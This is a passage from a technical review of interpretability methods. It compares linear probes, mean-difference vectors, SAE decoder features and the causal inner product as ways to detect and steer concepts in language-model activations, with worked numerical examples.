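The concept raises the first entry by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, but the noise in the two entries tends to rise and fall together. The best probe, *S*⁻¹δ, is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39° from the mean difference. As in the heartbeat example, the probe subtracts most of the second entry to cancel noise in the first. The mean difference direction, (1, 0), and the probe, (1, −0.8), both separate the class averages by 2, but the standard deviation within each class is 1 for the mean difference and 0.6 for the probe. With Gaussian scatter, the AUROC is 0.92 for the mean difference and 0.99 for the probe.

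Suppose three later neurons read this activation, with read-in weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −0.8). The table shows how much each neuron's input changes when the concept appears naturally and when a researcher adds a vector of length 1 in either direction.

| Read-in weights | Concept appears | Push along mean difference | Push along probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
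| (1, −0.8) | 2 | 1 | 1.28 |

The neuron with weights (1, −0.8) cancels noise as the probe does, so its cosine with the probe is 1. The neuron with weights (1, 0) responds to the concept as strongly but doesn't cancel the noise, and its cosine is 0.78. Such neurons could be enough for a network that averaged over many of them or needed only a rough signal. The neuron with weights (0, 1) has a cosine of −0.62 with the probe, although the concept has no effect on its average input. Someone comparing these cosines could easily conclude, wrongly, that this neuron reads the concept with a negative sign.

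Steering with the probe vector also disturbs that neuron. To raise the noise-cancelling neuron's input by 2, as the real concept does, a researcher would have to add the probe vector at a length of 1.56. This would lower the (0, 1) neuron's input by 0.98, about one standard deviation of its normal variation, and raise the (1, 0) neuron's input by only 1.22. Adding the mean difference at its full length of 2 raises the inputs of the noise-cancelling and (1, 0) neurons by 2 each and leaves the (0, 1) neuron's input unchanged, as the concept would.

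The example doesn't prove that the mean difference always steers better. If every later neuron had the weights (1, −0.8), steering along the probe vector would be most efficient and would disturb no other neuron. Haufe and colleagues' theorem is about where a signal appears in recordings. They point out that when experimenters control brain activity, for instance with light, and study the effect on behaviour, the model to interpret is instead one that predicts behaviour from the activity. Steering is an experiment of this kind, which is why Sadeghi and Becker measured the effects of a range of directions between the probe and the mean difference.

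*StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, applies the same geometry to language models, using an example from Marks and Tegmark's work on truth directions. True and false statements differ by a shift along one direction, the truth direction, and activations also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction to avoid this variation. StefanHex concludes that the tilted direction is the better probe but the wrong vector for steering, which should use the truth direction.

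To see the effect of the noise, a commenter on the post suggests shuffling each entry's values among examples of the same class before fitting the probe. This keeps the averages but removes the correlations between entries. In the two-entry example, the probe would change to (1, 0). If the entries had unequal variances, the probe would still give less weight to the noisier ones.

### Which comparison is like with like

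A neuron that uses a concept has to detect it in the residual stream, as a probe does, so probes should be compared with read-in weights, including the rows of the unembedding. Mean differences should be compared with write-out weights, because both describe what is added to the stream. This match is exact because the stream is a sum, so the mean difference at any layer is the sum of the differences that the token vectors and each earlier component contribute. A neuron contributes its write-out vector multiplied by the difference between its average activation with the concept and without it.

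Mixing the two kinds can make a real connection look weak. Suppose a component writes the concept along (1, 0) in the example above. The best probe for the concept has a cosine of only 0.78 with this write-out vector, even though nothing else writes the concept. Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix first would raise the cosine to 1. Nanda and colleagues mixed the two kinds when they compared the "empty" probe vectors with what Othello-GPT's first layer writes. The match was still close, which suggests that the filter and the pattern for "empty" point in similar directions in that network.

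However, the conversion returns the mean difference only for an unpenalised probe, and most probes in practice are trained with some penalty on large weights. Under a very heavy penalty, the probe in the example would already point along (1, 0). Multiplying it by the covariance matrix would then give (2, 0.8) if the classes are equally common, which is 22° from the mean difference, on the opposite side from the unpenalised probe. Anyone who has the labelled activations can avoid the problem by computing the mean difference directly.

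Like-with-like comparisons still leave two difficulties. The first is that the mean difference includes everything that correlates with the label in the data. If the true statements in a dataset were mostly about geography and the false ones about history, the mean difference would partly separate geography from history. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can't separate correlated brain processes either, and StefanHex deliberately leaves correlated features aside.

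The other difficulty is that researchers compute both vectors from activations and labels, without looking at what the later layers do. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this criticism of any method that uses only activations. In one example, ten neurons together compute the square of a number, and the output weights read a single combination of the ten. The activations also vary with the input along the nine perpendicular directions, which the network doesn't use, so the activations alone don't show which direction matters.

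### Must the best probe be the feature's own vector?

In the discussion below the Apollo post, one commenter wrote that the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering. Another objected that if a network represents a feature by a direction *v*, the best probe must surely be *v* as well, because no other vector of the same length has a larger dot product with *v*. A third pointed out that *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) had already described the problem as a "predict/control discrepancy".

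The objection doesn't account for other features. A probe needs to respond strongly to its own feature relative to everything else, and maximizing its dot product with *v* doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the network represents one feature by *v*₁ = (1, 0) and another by *v*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A probe along *v*₁ gives 1 for each unit of the first feature, but also 0.6 for each unit of the second. The vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to *v*₂, so it gives 1 for each unit of the first feature and 0 for the second. The objector later wrote that the best probe should probably be perpendicular to the other features' vectors, and that the objection might therefore fail.

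But one participant in the same discussion assigned the roles the other way round, using *v*₁ for probing and the perpendicular vector for steering, to keep the push from affecting other features. Whether this is right depends on how later layers read the second feature. Adding *v*₁ does not change how much of the second feature the activation contains, and a neuron that reads that feature with the noise-cancelling weights (0, 1.25) would receive no change. But a neuron whose read-in weights are *v*₂ would receive 0.6 from *v*₁ and nothing from the perpendicular vector (1, −0.75). Someone can therefore be right that detecting and steering need different vectors but wrong about which one to add. The only way to find out is to examine the read-in weights or run an intervention.

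Large language models probably represent many more features than they have dimensions, in which case no probe can be perpendicular to the vectors of all the other features. The best probe mostly avoids the features that vary most. Features that are rarely active add little variance, so if most of the interfering features are rare, the best probe stays close to the vector of the feature it detects, and the objection is nearly right.

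### When the two vectors nearly coincide

Even when activations vary more in some directions than in others, the Fisher discriminant points along the mean difference if that difference lies along a principal axis of the scatter, though this is unlikely to hold exactly in a trained network. Penalizing large weights also brings the vectors closer together, because it limits how far the probe can turn to cancel noise. This may partly explain why the ridge probe worked better in Emneby and colleagues' birth-year experiment.

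Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the mean difference with the direction of a logistic-regression probe in all 28 layers of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The labels distinguished 200 mathematical problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.85, falling from about 0.99 in the first layer to roughly 0.74 near layer 15. Random vectors in the model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.03, so the two methods clearly found related directions.

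But a cosine of 0.85 is an angle of 32°, and 0.74 is 42°, slightly more than in the example with three readers. Vectors this close can still have noticeably different side effects. Both directions separated the two groups perfectly in many layers, so the AUROC could not show which was the better detector.

The small dataset may also have contributed to the agreement. With fewer examples than dimensions, a probe can't fully estimate the scatter. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the classes are also separable, a logistic probe whose penalty shrinks to zero approaches the direction that separates them by the widest margin, which may not be the Fisher discriminant. Nabi ran no interventions, and a classifier that used only the words in the prompts was 96% accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether either direction would steer the model between reasoning and recall.

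### Encoders and decoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have both kinds of vector by design. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called features. Each feature has an encoder vector, used to compute how strongly the feature is present in the activation, and a decoder vector, which is multiplied by that strength and added to the sum.

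Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply Haufe and colleagues' distinction to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They treat the encoder as a set of probes without known labels and do not expect its vectors to represent the features cleanly. The decoder generates the activation, so they take its vectors as the features. Under the like-with-like rule, encoder vectors should be compared with read-in weights and decoder vectors with write-out weights. Researchers who steer with an SAE usually raise a feature's strength and run the decoder, which amounts to adding a multiple of the decoder vector.

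Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that most features of the SAEs they examined steer poorly even with their decoder vectors. They sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they passed the decoder vector through the final normalisation and the unembedding, recorded the 20 tokens with the highest logits, and then computed two scores.

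The input score measures whether the feature responds to those same tokens. Arad and colleagues took up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and picked the token in each sentence on which the feature was most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the feature's 20.

The output score measures whether the feature makes the model produce its tokens. Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's strength by ten times the strongest feature activation at that point. They then took whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranked highest and multiplied its probability by a factor that falls from nearly 1 for the top-ranked token in the vocabulary to 0 for the lowest-ranked. The output score is this product minus the same product computed without raising the feature's strength.

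Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, and in the last third the reverse was true. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Such features can still be useful, because both scores depend on a list of tokens. A feature that detected false statements perfectly would have a low input score unless false statements happened to contain the 20 tokens on its list.

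Two examples illustrate these scores. A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". Steering moderately with it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

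The push in layer 8 worked as expected from the filter-and-pattern argument. It added "the last word was *primary*" to the stream, and the later layers processed that information correctly. It failed as steering only because the researchers wanted the model to output "primary", and the model outputs something else when "primary" is the word it has just received. The difference between input and output features is therefore separate from the difference between encoder and decoder vectors. A researcher can have the right vector for a concept and still not get the intended behaviour, because the network uses the concept for another purpose.

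Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. Some of this improvement is expected, since the score and the test are both based on the same tokens.

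AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu and co-workers, is a more independent test, because another language model judges whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, selection raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the lower scores that Wu and co-workers had published for SAEs. The selected features also beat the published scores for the mean difference, which were 0.322 and 0.158 at the same layers. However, selection drops weak features together with their concepts, so these averages cover different sets of concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

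Jørgensen and Hansen combined the output score with a better test of detection. They matched features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only those that were active on posts with the right tag and had an output score of at least 0.001. On AxBench, steering with these features' decoder vectors performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but worse than prompting.

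## The causal inner product and the geometry of the unembedding

Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filters to patterns depends on how the activations vary. At a transformer's last layer, a conversion can instead use the weights that read the activations, because only the unembedding still reads the residual stream and anyone with the model can inspect its weights. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies which vector detects a concept at that point and which vector changes it without changing other concepts. It also shows how to convert one into the other using only the unembedding matrix.

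### Concepts as pairs of tokens

The context vector λ(*x*) is the final residual-stream vector at the end of a text *x*, after the last normalisation. The token vector γ(*y*) is the unembedding row of the token *y*. The model's probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)).

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as a property of the next token that can change on its own, such as whether a noun refers to a man or a woman. They specify each concept with counterfactual pairs, tokens that differ only in that property, like "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can take any combination of values. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not causally separable from the choice between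 English and Russian, because a word can't be changed to both French and Russian.

The unembedding represents a concept linearly if the token vectors of every counterfactual pair differ in the same direction, which is the concept's token difference. For gender, γ("queen") − γ("king") must be a positive multiple of γ("woman") − γ("man").

### The ideal probe and the ideal push

When we compare the probabilities of two tokens, the normalising sum in the softmax cancels, which leaves

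log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

So if we know that the next word is one of these two, a linear probe whose weights are the token difference gives the exact log-odds. This probe isn't fitted to data, so it can't pick up accidental correlations. If French texts were more often about men, a fitted probe for gender might partly detect French, but the token difference would not. For this reason, Park, Choe and Veitch suggest regarding it as an ideal probe.

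Adding a vector *v* to the context vector changes a concept's log-odds by the dot product of *v* with the concept's token difference. An ideal push for a concept W therefore has a positive dot product with W's token difference and a zero dot product with that of every concept causally separable from W. In *d* dimensions, *d* − 1 separable concepts are enough to fix the push's direction if their token differences and W's are linearly independent, and this direction need not be parallel to the probe.

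A vocabulary of four tokens in two dimensions shows the difference. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). Changing the gender from male to female (W) adds (1, 0) in both languages, and changing the language from English to French (Z) adds (1, 1) for both genders.

| Vector added to the context | Change in log-odds of female over male | Change in log-odds of French over English |
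|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the probe for gender | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1), the push for gender | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), the push for French | 0 | 1 |

Adding the gender probe direction shifts the output toward French as much as toward female. The direction that changes only gender is 45° from the probe.

An inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, can convert one into the other. Any symmetric positive-definite matrix *M* defines an inner product by *a* · *Mb*. Park, Choe and Veitch call an inner product causal if it makes the token differences of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Multiplying W's token difference by such an *M* gives a vector that has a dot product of zero with every separable concept's token difference and a positive one with W's own. That vector is the ideal push. In the example, the matrix

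*M* = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

makes W and Z orthogonal. It turns the gender probe (1, 0) into the push (1, −1), and the language probe (1, 1) into the push (0, 1).

The softmax gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every context vector by the inverse transpose of *A*, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the angles between token vectors can change. In a real transformer, the earlier layers can make the matching change to the context vectors for some choices of *A*, but not all. With RMSNorm, for example, doubling one entry of the final gain and halving the matching column of the unembedding leaves every output unchanged but changes the cosines between the unembedding's rows.

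### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Finding *M* directly from its definition would require reliable token differences for thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch avoid this with an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random, knowing that it is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, the dot products of a random token vector with the pushes for two separable concepts should be uncorrelated. The assumption applies to the vocabulary with each token counted once, not to running text, where gender and language might well be correlated.

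Suppose that *d* concepts are all causally separable from one another, and let their token differences be the columns of a matrix *G*. The pushes are then the rows of *G*⁻¹, up to length, because each row has a dot product of 1 with its own column and 0 with the others. If random tokens have uncorrelated scores along these rows, *G*⁻¹ Cov(γ) *G*⁻ᵀ is diagonal, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding rows. Its inverse, *G*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *G*, is also diagonal, so Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes all *d* concepts orthogonal and is a causal inner product. The steering direction for a concept is therefore its token difference multiplied by the inverse covariance of the unembedding rows.

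In the four-token vocabulary, this inverse covariance is exactly 4*M*. But if "reine" is missing, every French token is masculine and the assumption fails. The recipe then gives a push along (2, −1), which changes the log-odds of French half as much as the log-odds of gender. Real vocabularies have gaps like this. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no token vector of its own.

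The recipe also makes sense without any assumption about concepts. When we add *v* to a context vector, *v* · Cov(γ)*v* is the variance of the resulting logit changes across the vocabulary. Of all the vectors that raise a probe's score by a given amount, the one along Cov(γ)⁻¹*w* gives the smallest variance. It changes the logits as little as possible if we count every token equally, however unlikely that token is in the context.

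### Experiments on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They chose 27 concepts: 22 relations from a standard set of word analogies, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common words and rarer synonyms. They estimated each concept's token difference by averaging over its counterfactual pairs, of which there were between 4 and 63.

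To check whether the pairs shared a direction, they left out one pair at a time and compared it with the average of the others. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up with the average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and most of the exceptions made sense. The ten verb-form concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

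The ordinary inner product did nearly as well as the causal one on LLaMA-2, which surprised Park, Choe and Veitch. It failed most clearly on the contrast between common and rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings. How much the conversion matters therefore depends on the model. If the unembedding rows vary about equally in all directions, Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the probe and the push point in nearly the same direction.

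The token differences also worked as probes. Park, Choe and Veitch computed the difference for French and Spanish from the unembedding alone, and it separated random passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones. The difference for gender did not separate them.

The steering experiment used 15 prompts that the model would continue with "king". Adding the gender steering vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" unchanged. After "Long live the", adding the vector with enough strength made "queen" the most likely word, and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman".

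The log-odds results are weaker evidence than they look. Only the unembedding acts on the context vector after the push, so the change in log-odds is a dot product of two known vectors, which is the same for every prompt and which we could compute without running the model. The test shows that "queen" minus "king" lies close to the average gender difference and that gender and capitalisation are nearly orthogonal under the inner product. The comparison of the 27 concepts had already covered this. Park, Choe and Veitch also checked that random tokens' scores along the pushes for separable concepts are uncorrelated. But with this estimator, the covariance of two concepts' scores equals the inner product of their token differences, so the check repeats the same measurement.

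### When the two conversions agree

We now have two ways to turn a probe *w* into a push. The pattern recipe multiplies it by the covariance of the activations, Σ, and the causal recipe multiplies it by Cov(γ)⁻¹. They give the same direction for every probe only if Σ is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹. That would require the activations to vary most in the directions where the token vectors vary least, in exact inverse proportion.

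The two recipes agree under weaker conditions for a single probe. In the four-token example, they agree on gender whenever the log-odds of gender and of language are uncorrelated across contexts. Suppose instead that these log-odds have equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, because the French contexts are more often about men. The pattern recipe then gives (1, −1.5), which raises the log-odds of female over male by 1 and lowers those of French over English by 0.5. The causal recipe still gives (1, −1).

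Which result is better depends on the purpose. The pattern reproduces what typically happens in the data when gender changes, including other changes that tend to accompany it. The causal recipe is meant to change gender alone, but it relies on the assumption about the vocabulary and can be used only where the unembedding reads the stream.

### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

The most prominent objection concerns a follow-up paper, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and to hierarchies of such concepts. It predicts, among other things, that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal". Experiments on Gemma-2B agreed with this.

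Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) replied to the preprint in a LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the token vectors (transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions) and then using the ordinary inner product. Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening makes vectors as orthogonal as it can. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the token vectors orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test.

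Suppose the vocabulary is the letters *a* to *f*, the first three are "bleggs", and *a* is a kind of blegg called a "lant". Suppose also that the whitened token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and that the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three token vectors. Then the "blegg" vector has a dot product of 1/3 with both the "lant" vector and itself, so "lant" minus "blegg" is orthogonal to "blegg". (The post uses the sum of the three token vectors, for which this relation fails.) Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B have a typical cosine of only 0.02.

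Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiments with emotion words, categories of unrelated objects, and a random, untrained unembedding. The plots looked much like the original ones. They found the result for joy and sadness especially troubling because they expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

One of the authors of the 2025 paper had already replied in the comments on an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. According to the reply, the plot for joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the typical chance value. The authors had also added controls to their paper:

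- When they replaced the parent concept with a random one, the orthogonality disappeared.
- When they shuffled the token vectors among the tokens, the orthogonality remained. A child concept's tokens are also among its parent's tokens, and this overlap was enough to produce it.
- When they estimated parent and child from separate data, which removes the overlap, the real token vectors still gave orthogonality and the shuffled ones did not.

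Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that the control with a random parent is weak. If *m* is the vector for "mammal" and *r* is the random parent, the test measures (*m* − *r*) · *r*, which equals *m* · *r* − *r* · *r*. In high dimensions *m* · *r* is close to zero, but *r* · *r* is the squared length of *r*, so the result was very unlikely to be zero.

The control with separate data is better. By the same algebra, orthogonality requires *m* · *r* to match *r* · *r*, so the words for mammals must share a component with animal words that were not used to estimate the mammal vector. High dimensionality alone wouldn't produce this. The result shows that the trained unembedding gives animal words a shared component, although another inner product might show it too.

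The critics accepted that the new controls were much better. The authors also argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not be opposites. The critics still worried about steering, because adding joy can't remove sadness if the two are orthogonal. This concern applies when sadness and joy have separate vectors. In the 2023 framework, the change from sad to joyful would be a single concept, and subtracting its vector would reverse the change.

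For the original 27 concepts, the objection makes near-orthogonality much less informative, because random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal. The overlaps among verb forms and among languages are better evidence of structure, since chance would not produce them. The objection doesn't affect the steering recipe. If two token differences are orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹, whatever the cause, steering for one leaves the log-odds of the other unchanged. But this doesn't show that the model learned to treat the two as separate concepts.

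### Other limits of the 2023 framework

The causal inner product is not unique. Park, Choe and Veitch acknowledge that requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal leaves *d* numbers free, and that they have no principle beyond convenience for choosing them. In the four-token example, the matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 5]] also makes gender and language orthogonal. The pushes for both concepts keep the same directions, and only the length of the push for French changes.

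The choice matters for concepts that mix the two. The difference between "king" and "reine" is (2, 1). The original matrix turns it into (1, 0), which raises both log-odds equally, while the alternative turns it into (1, 3), which raises the log-odds of French four times as much as those of gender. The two resulting directions are 72° apart. The free numbers thus determine how much each basic concept counts, which the orthogonality requirement leaves open.

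Relying on token pairs is also a limitation. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Many concepts that interest safety researchers, such as truthfulness, have no counterfactual tokens. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) replace the token pairs with pairs of contrasting prompts. They divide the difference in activations for each pair by its length, either Euclidean or measured with the unembedding covariance, and add up the results.

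In Nguyen and Leng's method, the metric only sets how much weight each pair of prompts gets. If all the differences have about the same length under either metric, both metrics give nearly the plain mean difference. The method avoids most of the dispute over metrics, but it lacks the guarantee that made the token difference attractive, because a difference between prompts can include anything that happens to differ between them.

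The theory also covers only the last layer. Its proofs start from the formula that applies the unembedding directly to the context vector, and Lee and colleagues stress that they therefore do not justify claims about earlier layers. Park, Choe and Veitch leave intermediate layers to future work. Most steering takes place in those layers, where the activation still has to pass through attention heads and neurons that the unembedding covariance does not describe.

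### Dual steering

Even at the last layer, the 2023 method weights all 32,000 tokens equally, although only a few are plausible in any given context. In their 2026 paper on the geometry of softmax, Park and colleagues criticise this method, which three of them had developed, because it uses logit differences instead of probabilities. An intervention can leave the difference between the logits of "King" and "king" unchanged while raising an unrelated token's logit, which lowers the probability of both.

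Park and colleagues describe each context in a second way, by the average of all token vectors weighted by their probabilities in that context:

φ(λ) = Σ P(*y* | λ) γ(*y*)

The vector φ lies in what they call the dual space. As long as no direction leaves all the probabilities unchanged, λ and φ describe the same distribution, but moving in a straight line changes that distribution differently in each space. Halfway between a context vector that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", the model favours words that suit both contexts, such as "the". Halfway between their dual vectors, it predicts the average of the two distributions, so both cities stay likely.

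Probes belong in the dual space. At the last layer the ideal probe is a difference between token vectors, and φ is an average of token vectors, so it makes sense to add them. Dual steering therefore replaces λ₀ + *t*β, where β is the probe vector, with

φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + *t*β

and then finds the context vector λ that satisfies this equation.

The main theorem is that, among all context vectors that give the probe a chosen score, dual steering leads to the one that changes the model's predictions least, if such a vector exists. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original distribution to the new one. The proof uses the gradient of this divergence with respect to the new context vector, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At a minimum with the probe's score held fixed, this gradient must be parallel to β.

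According to the theorem's other part, dual steering also best preserves everything apart from the target concept. This result assumes that the concept divides the probability of every counterfactual pair in the same proportion, so if "mother" is three times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle". It also assumes that the probe's score alone determines the probability of the concept. Park and colleagues call this a stringent requirement, because a probe trained on a limited dataset may stop tracking the concept once steering moves the activation away from that data.

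For a small step Δλ, dual steering reduces to

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities in the current context, and ε is a small number. If the covariance has an inverse, the step is that inverse applied to the probe. This is the 2023 recipe with the context's own probabilities in place of equal weights.

If all four tokens in the earlier example are equally likely, the step for gender points along (1, −1), as before. If the context is certainly English, only "king" and "queen" have any probability, and their vectors differ only along (1, 0). To a first approximation, (1, 0) and (1, −1) then have the same effect on the probabilities, because there are no French words whose probabilities could change. Adding the probe itself is therefore harmless in this context, but not when all four tokens are equally likely.

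The English context also poses a practical problem because its covariance has no inverse. If the only likely words are "father" and "uncle", there may be no solution for gender, because they do not vary in gender. Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance and take many short steps. If the probe is perpendicular to all the variation among the likely words, a step follows the probe's direction, as in ordinary steering. Once the steps have made other words more likely, the covariance begins to affect their direction.

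They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with contexts from web text. The concepts were three changes of verb form and the change from English to French. One context ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", where the aim was to put the next verb in the third person. Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through the change, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

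Ordinary steering and dual steering could both bring the probability of the target concept close to 1. Dual steering kept the total probability of the counterfactual pairs steadier and caused less change in the distribution and ranking of everything else. The results were similar for MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. When Park and colleagues steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, ordinary steering temporarily ranked a picture of both animals first.

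However, the main comparison used a probe made from the mean difference of the dual vectors. Under the theory, a dual vector should not be added to a context vector, so ordinary steering was at a disadvantage. Ordinary steering with the mean difference of the context vectors also kept unintended changes small for several concepts, as measured by KL divergence, though the ranking of unrelated words could still shift a lot. This fits the earlier argument for steering with the mean difference, which needs no conversion. Dual steering is most useful to someone who has only a probe.

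### Which claims need a metric

The dispute over the causal inner product is part of a wider question about which statements about linear representations depend on a choice of metric. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies such statements by the changes of coordinates that leave them true. If every activation *x* becomes *Ax*, a mean difference is also multiplied by *A*, while a probe vector must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of *A* to give the same scores.

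If a linear probe can recover a concept, or several pairs of activations differ by the same vector, this is therefore true in any coordinates. Cosines and orthogonality require an inner product but not a unit of length, while a claim about the size of a push requires both. Researchers who use cosines as evidence for a linear representation have chosen an inner product, even if the hypothesis itself doesn't need one. A ridge probe's penalty on large weights also assumes an inner product, so the probe's direction depends on the coordinates even before it is compared with another direction.

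Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can turn probe vectors into steering vectors consistently under all changes of coordinates. The pattern recipe and the causal recipe avoid this limit because they don't use the probe alone. The pattern recipe also uses the covariance of the activations, and the causal recipe uses the covariance of the token vectors, both of which change with the coordinates. The resulting steering vectors have the same effect on the model in any coordinates, whereas the effect of adding the probe directly depends on the coordinates. The two recipes can still disagree, so we can't choose between them on consistency alone.

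Inside attention heads, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in a stronger sense. In a standard head, we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by its inverse transpose without changing what the model computes. The angle between two query vectors inside the head therefore depends on the particular weights, not only on the function they compute. The change does not affect the residual stream, so angles there do not have this problem.

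A fair reply is that researchers study one trained network with one set of weights, and its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask for evidence that the angles stay similar across training runs before anyone draws general conclusions from them. They also think that naming the inner product turns Golechha and colleagues' objection into a precise question about which inner product supports the claimed orthogonality, but they do not answer that question. Researchers still use the 2023 inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to compare concepts across languages, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to put contexts and tokens into one space.

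In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) compare metrics at intermediate layers in a small experiment. They split each activation of LLaMA-3.2 3B into a part along the directions in which changes to the input would move it and a remainder perpendicular to them, and tested how well related words could be read from each part. The metric determines what counts as perpendicular. With the ordinary metric, most of the readable information was in the first part. Whitening by the activation covariance made that part less informative and the remainder much more informative. A third metric is based on how strongly each direction affects the output probabilities, and at the last layer it is the metric behind dual steering. It gave results similar to the ordinary metric. They did not convert probes into pushes, but their results suggest that whitening can be a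 poor choice at intermediate layers, where the theory gives no reason to expect it to work.

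## Direct logit attribution and comparison with read-in weights

Some researchers who would rather not choose a metric compare probe directions with the weights that later layers use to read the residual stream. Anyone with the model can copy these weights exactly, whereas probes and mean differences are estimates that depend on the choice of examples and labels. If the network uses a probe direction, some later component must have weights that pick it up. These weights are easiest to look for at the unembedding, where the method is called direct logit attribution.

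### Splitting a logit into contributions

Write the final residual stream as *x* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, with one term for the token vector and one for each neuron or attention head. Let *u* be a token's unembedding row with the final gain folded in, and let σ be the scale that the final normalisation divides by. Leaving out constant biases, the token's logit is

*u* · *x* / σ = *u* · *c*₁/σ + *u* · *c*₂/σ + … + *u* · *c*ₙ/σ

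Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution. The equation is exact if σ has the value it had in the run. But σ depends on all of *x*, so removing one component would change the scale for all the others. Direct logit attribution ignores this by holding σ fixed. A contribution is therefore a component's share of the logit in that run, and removing the component may change the logit by a different amount.

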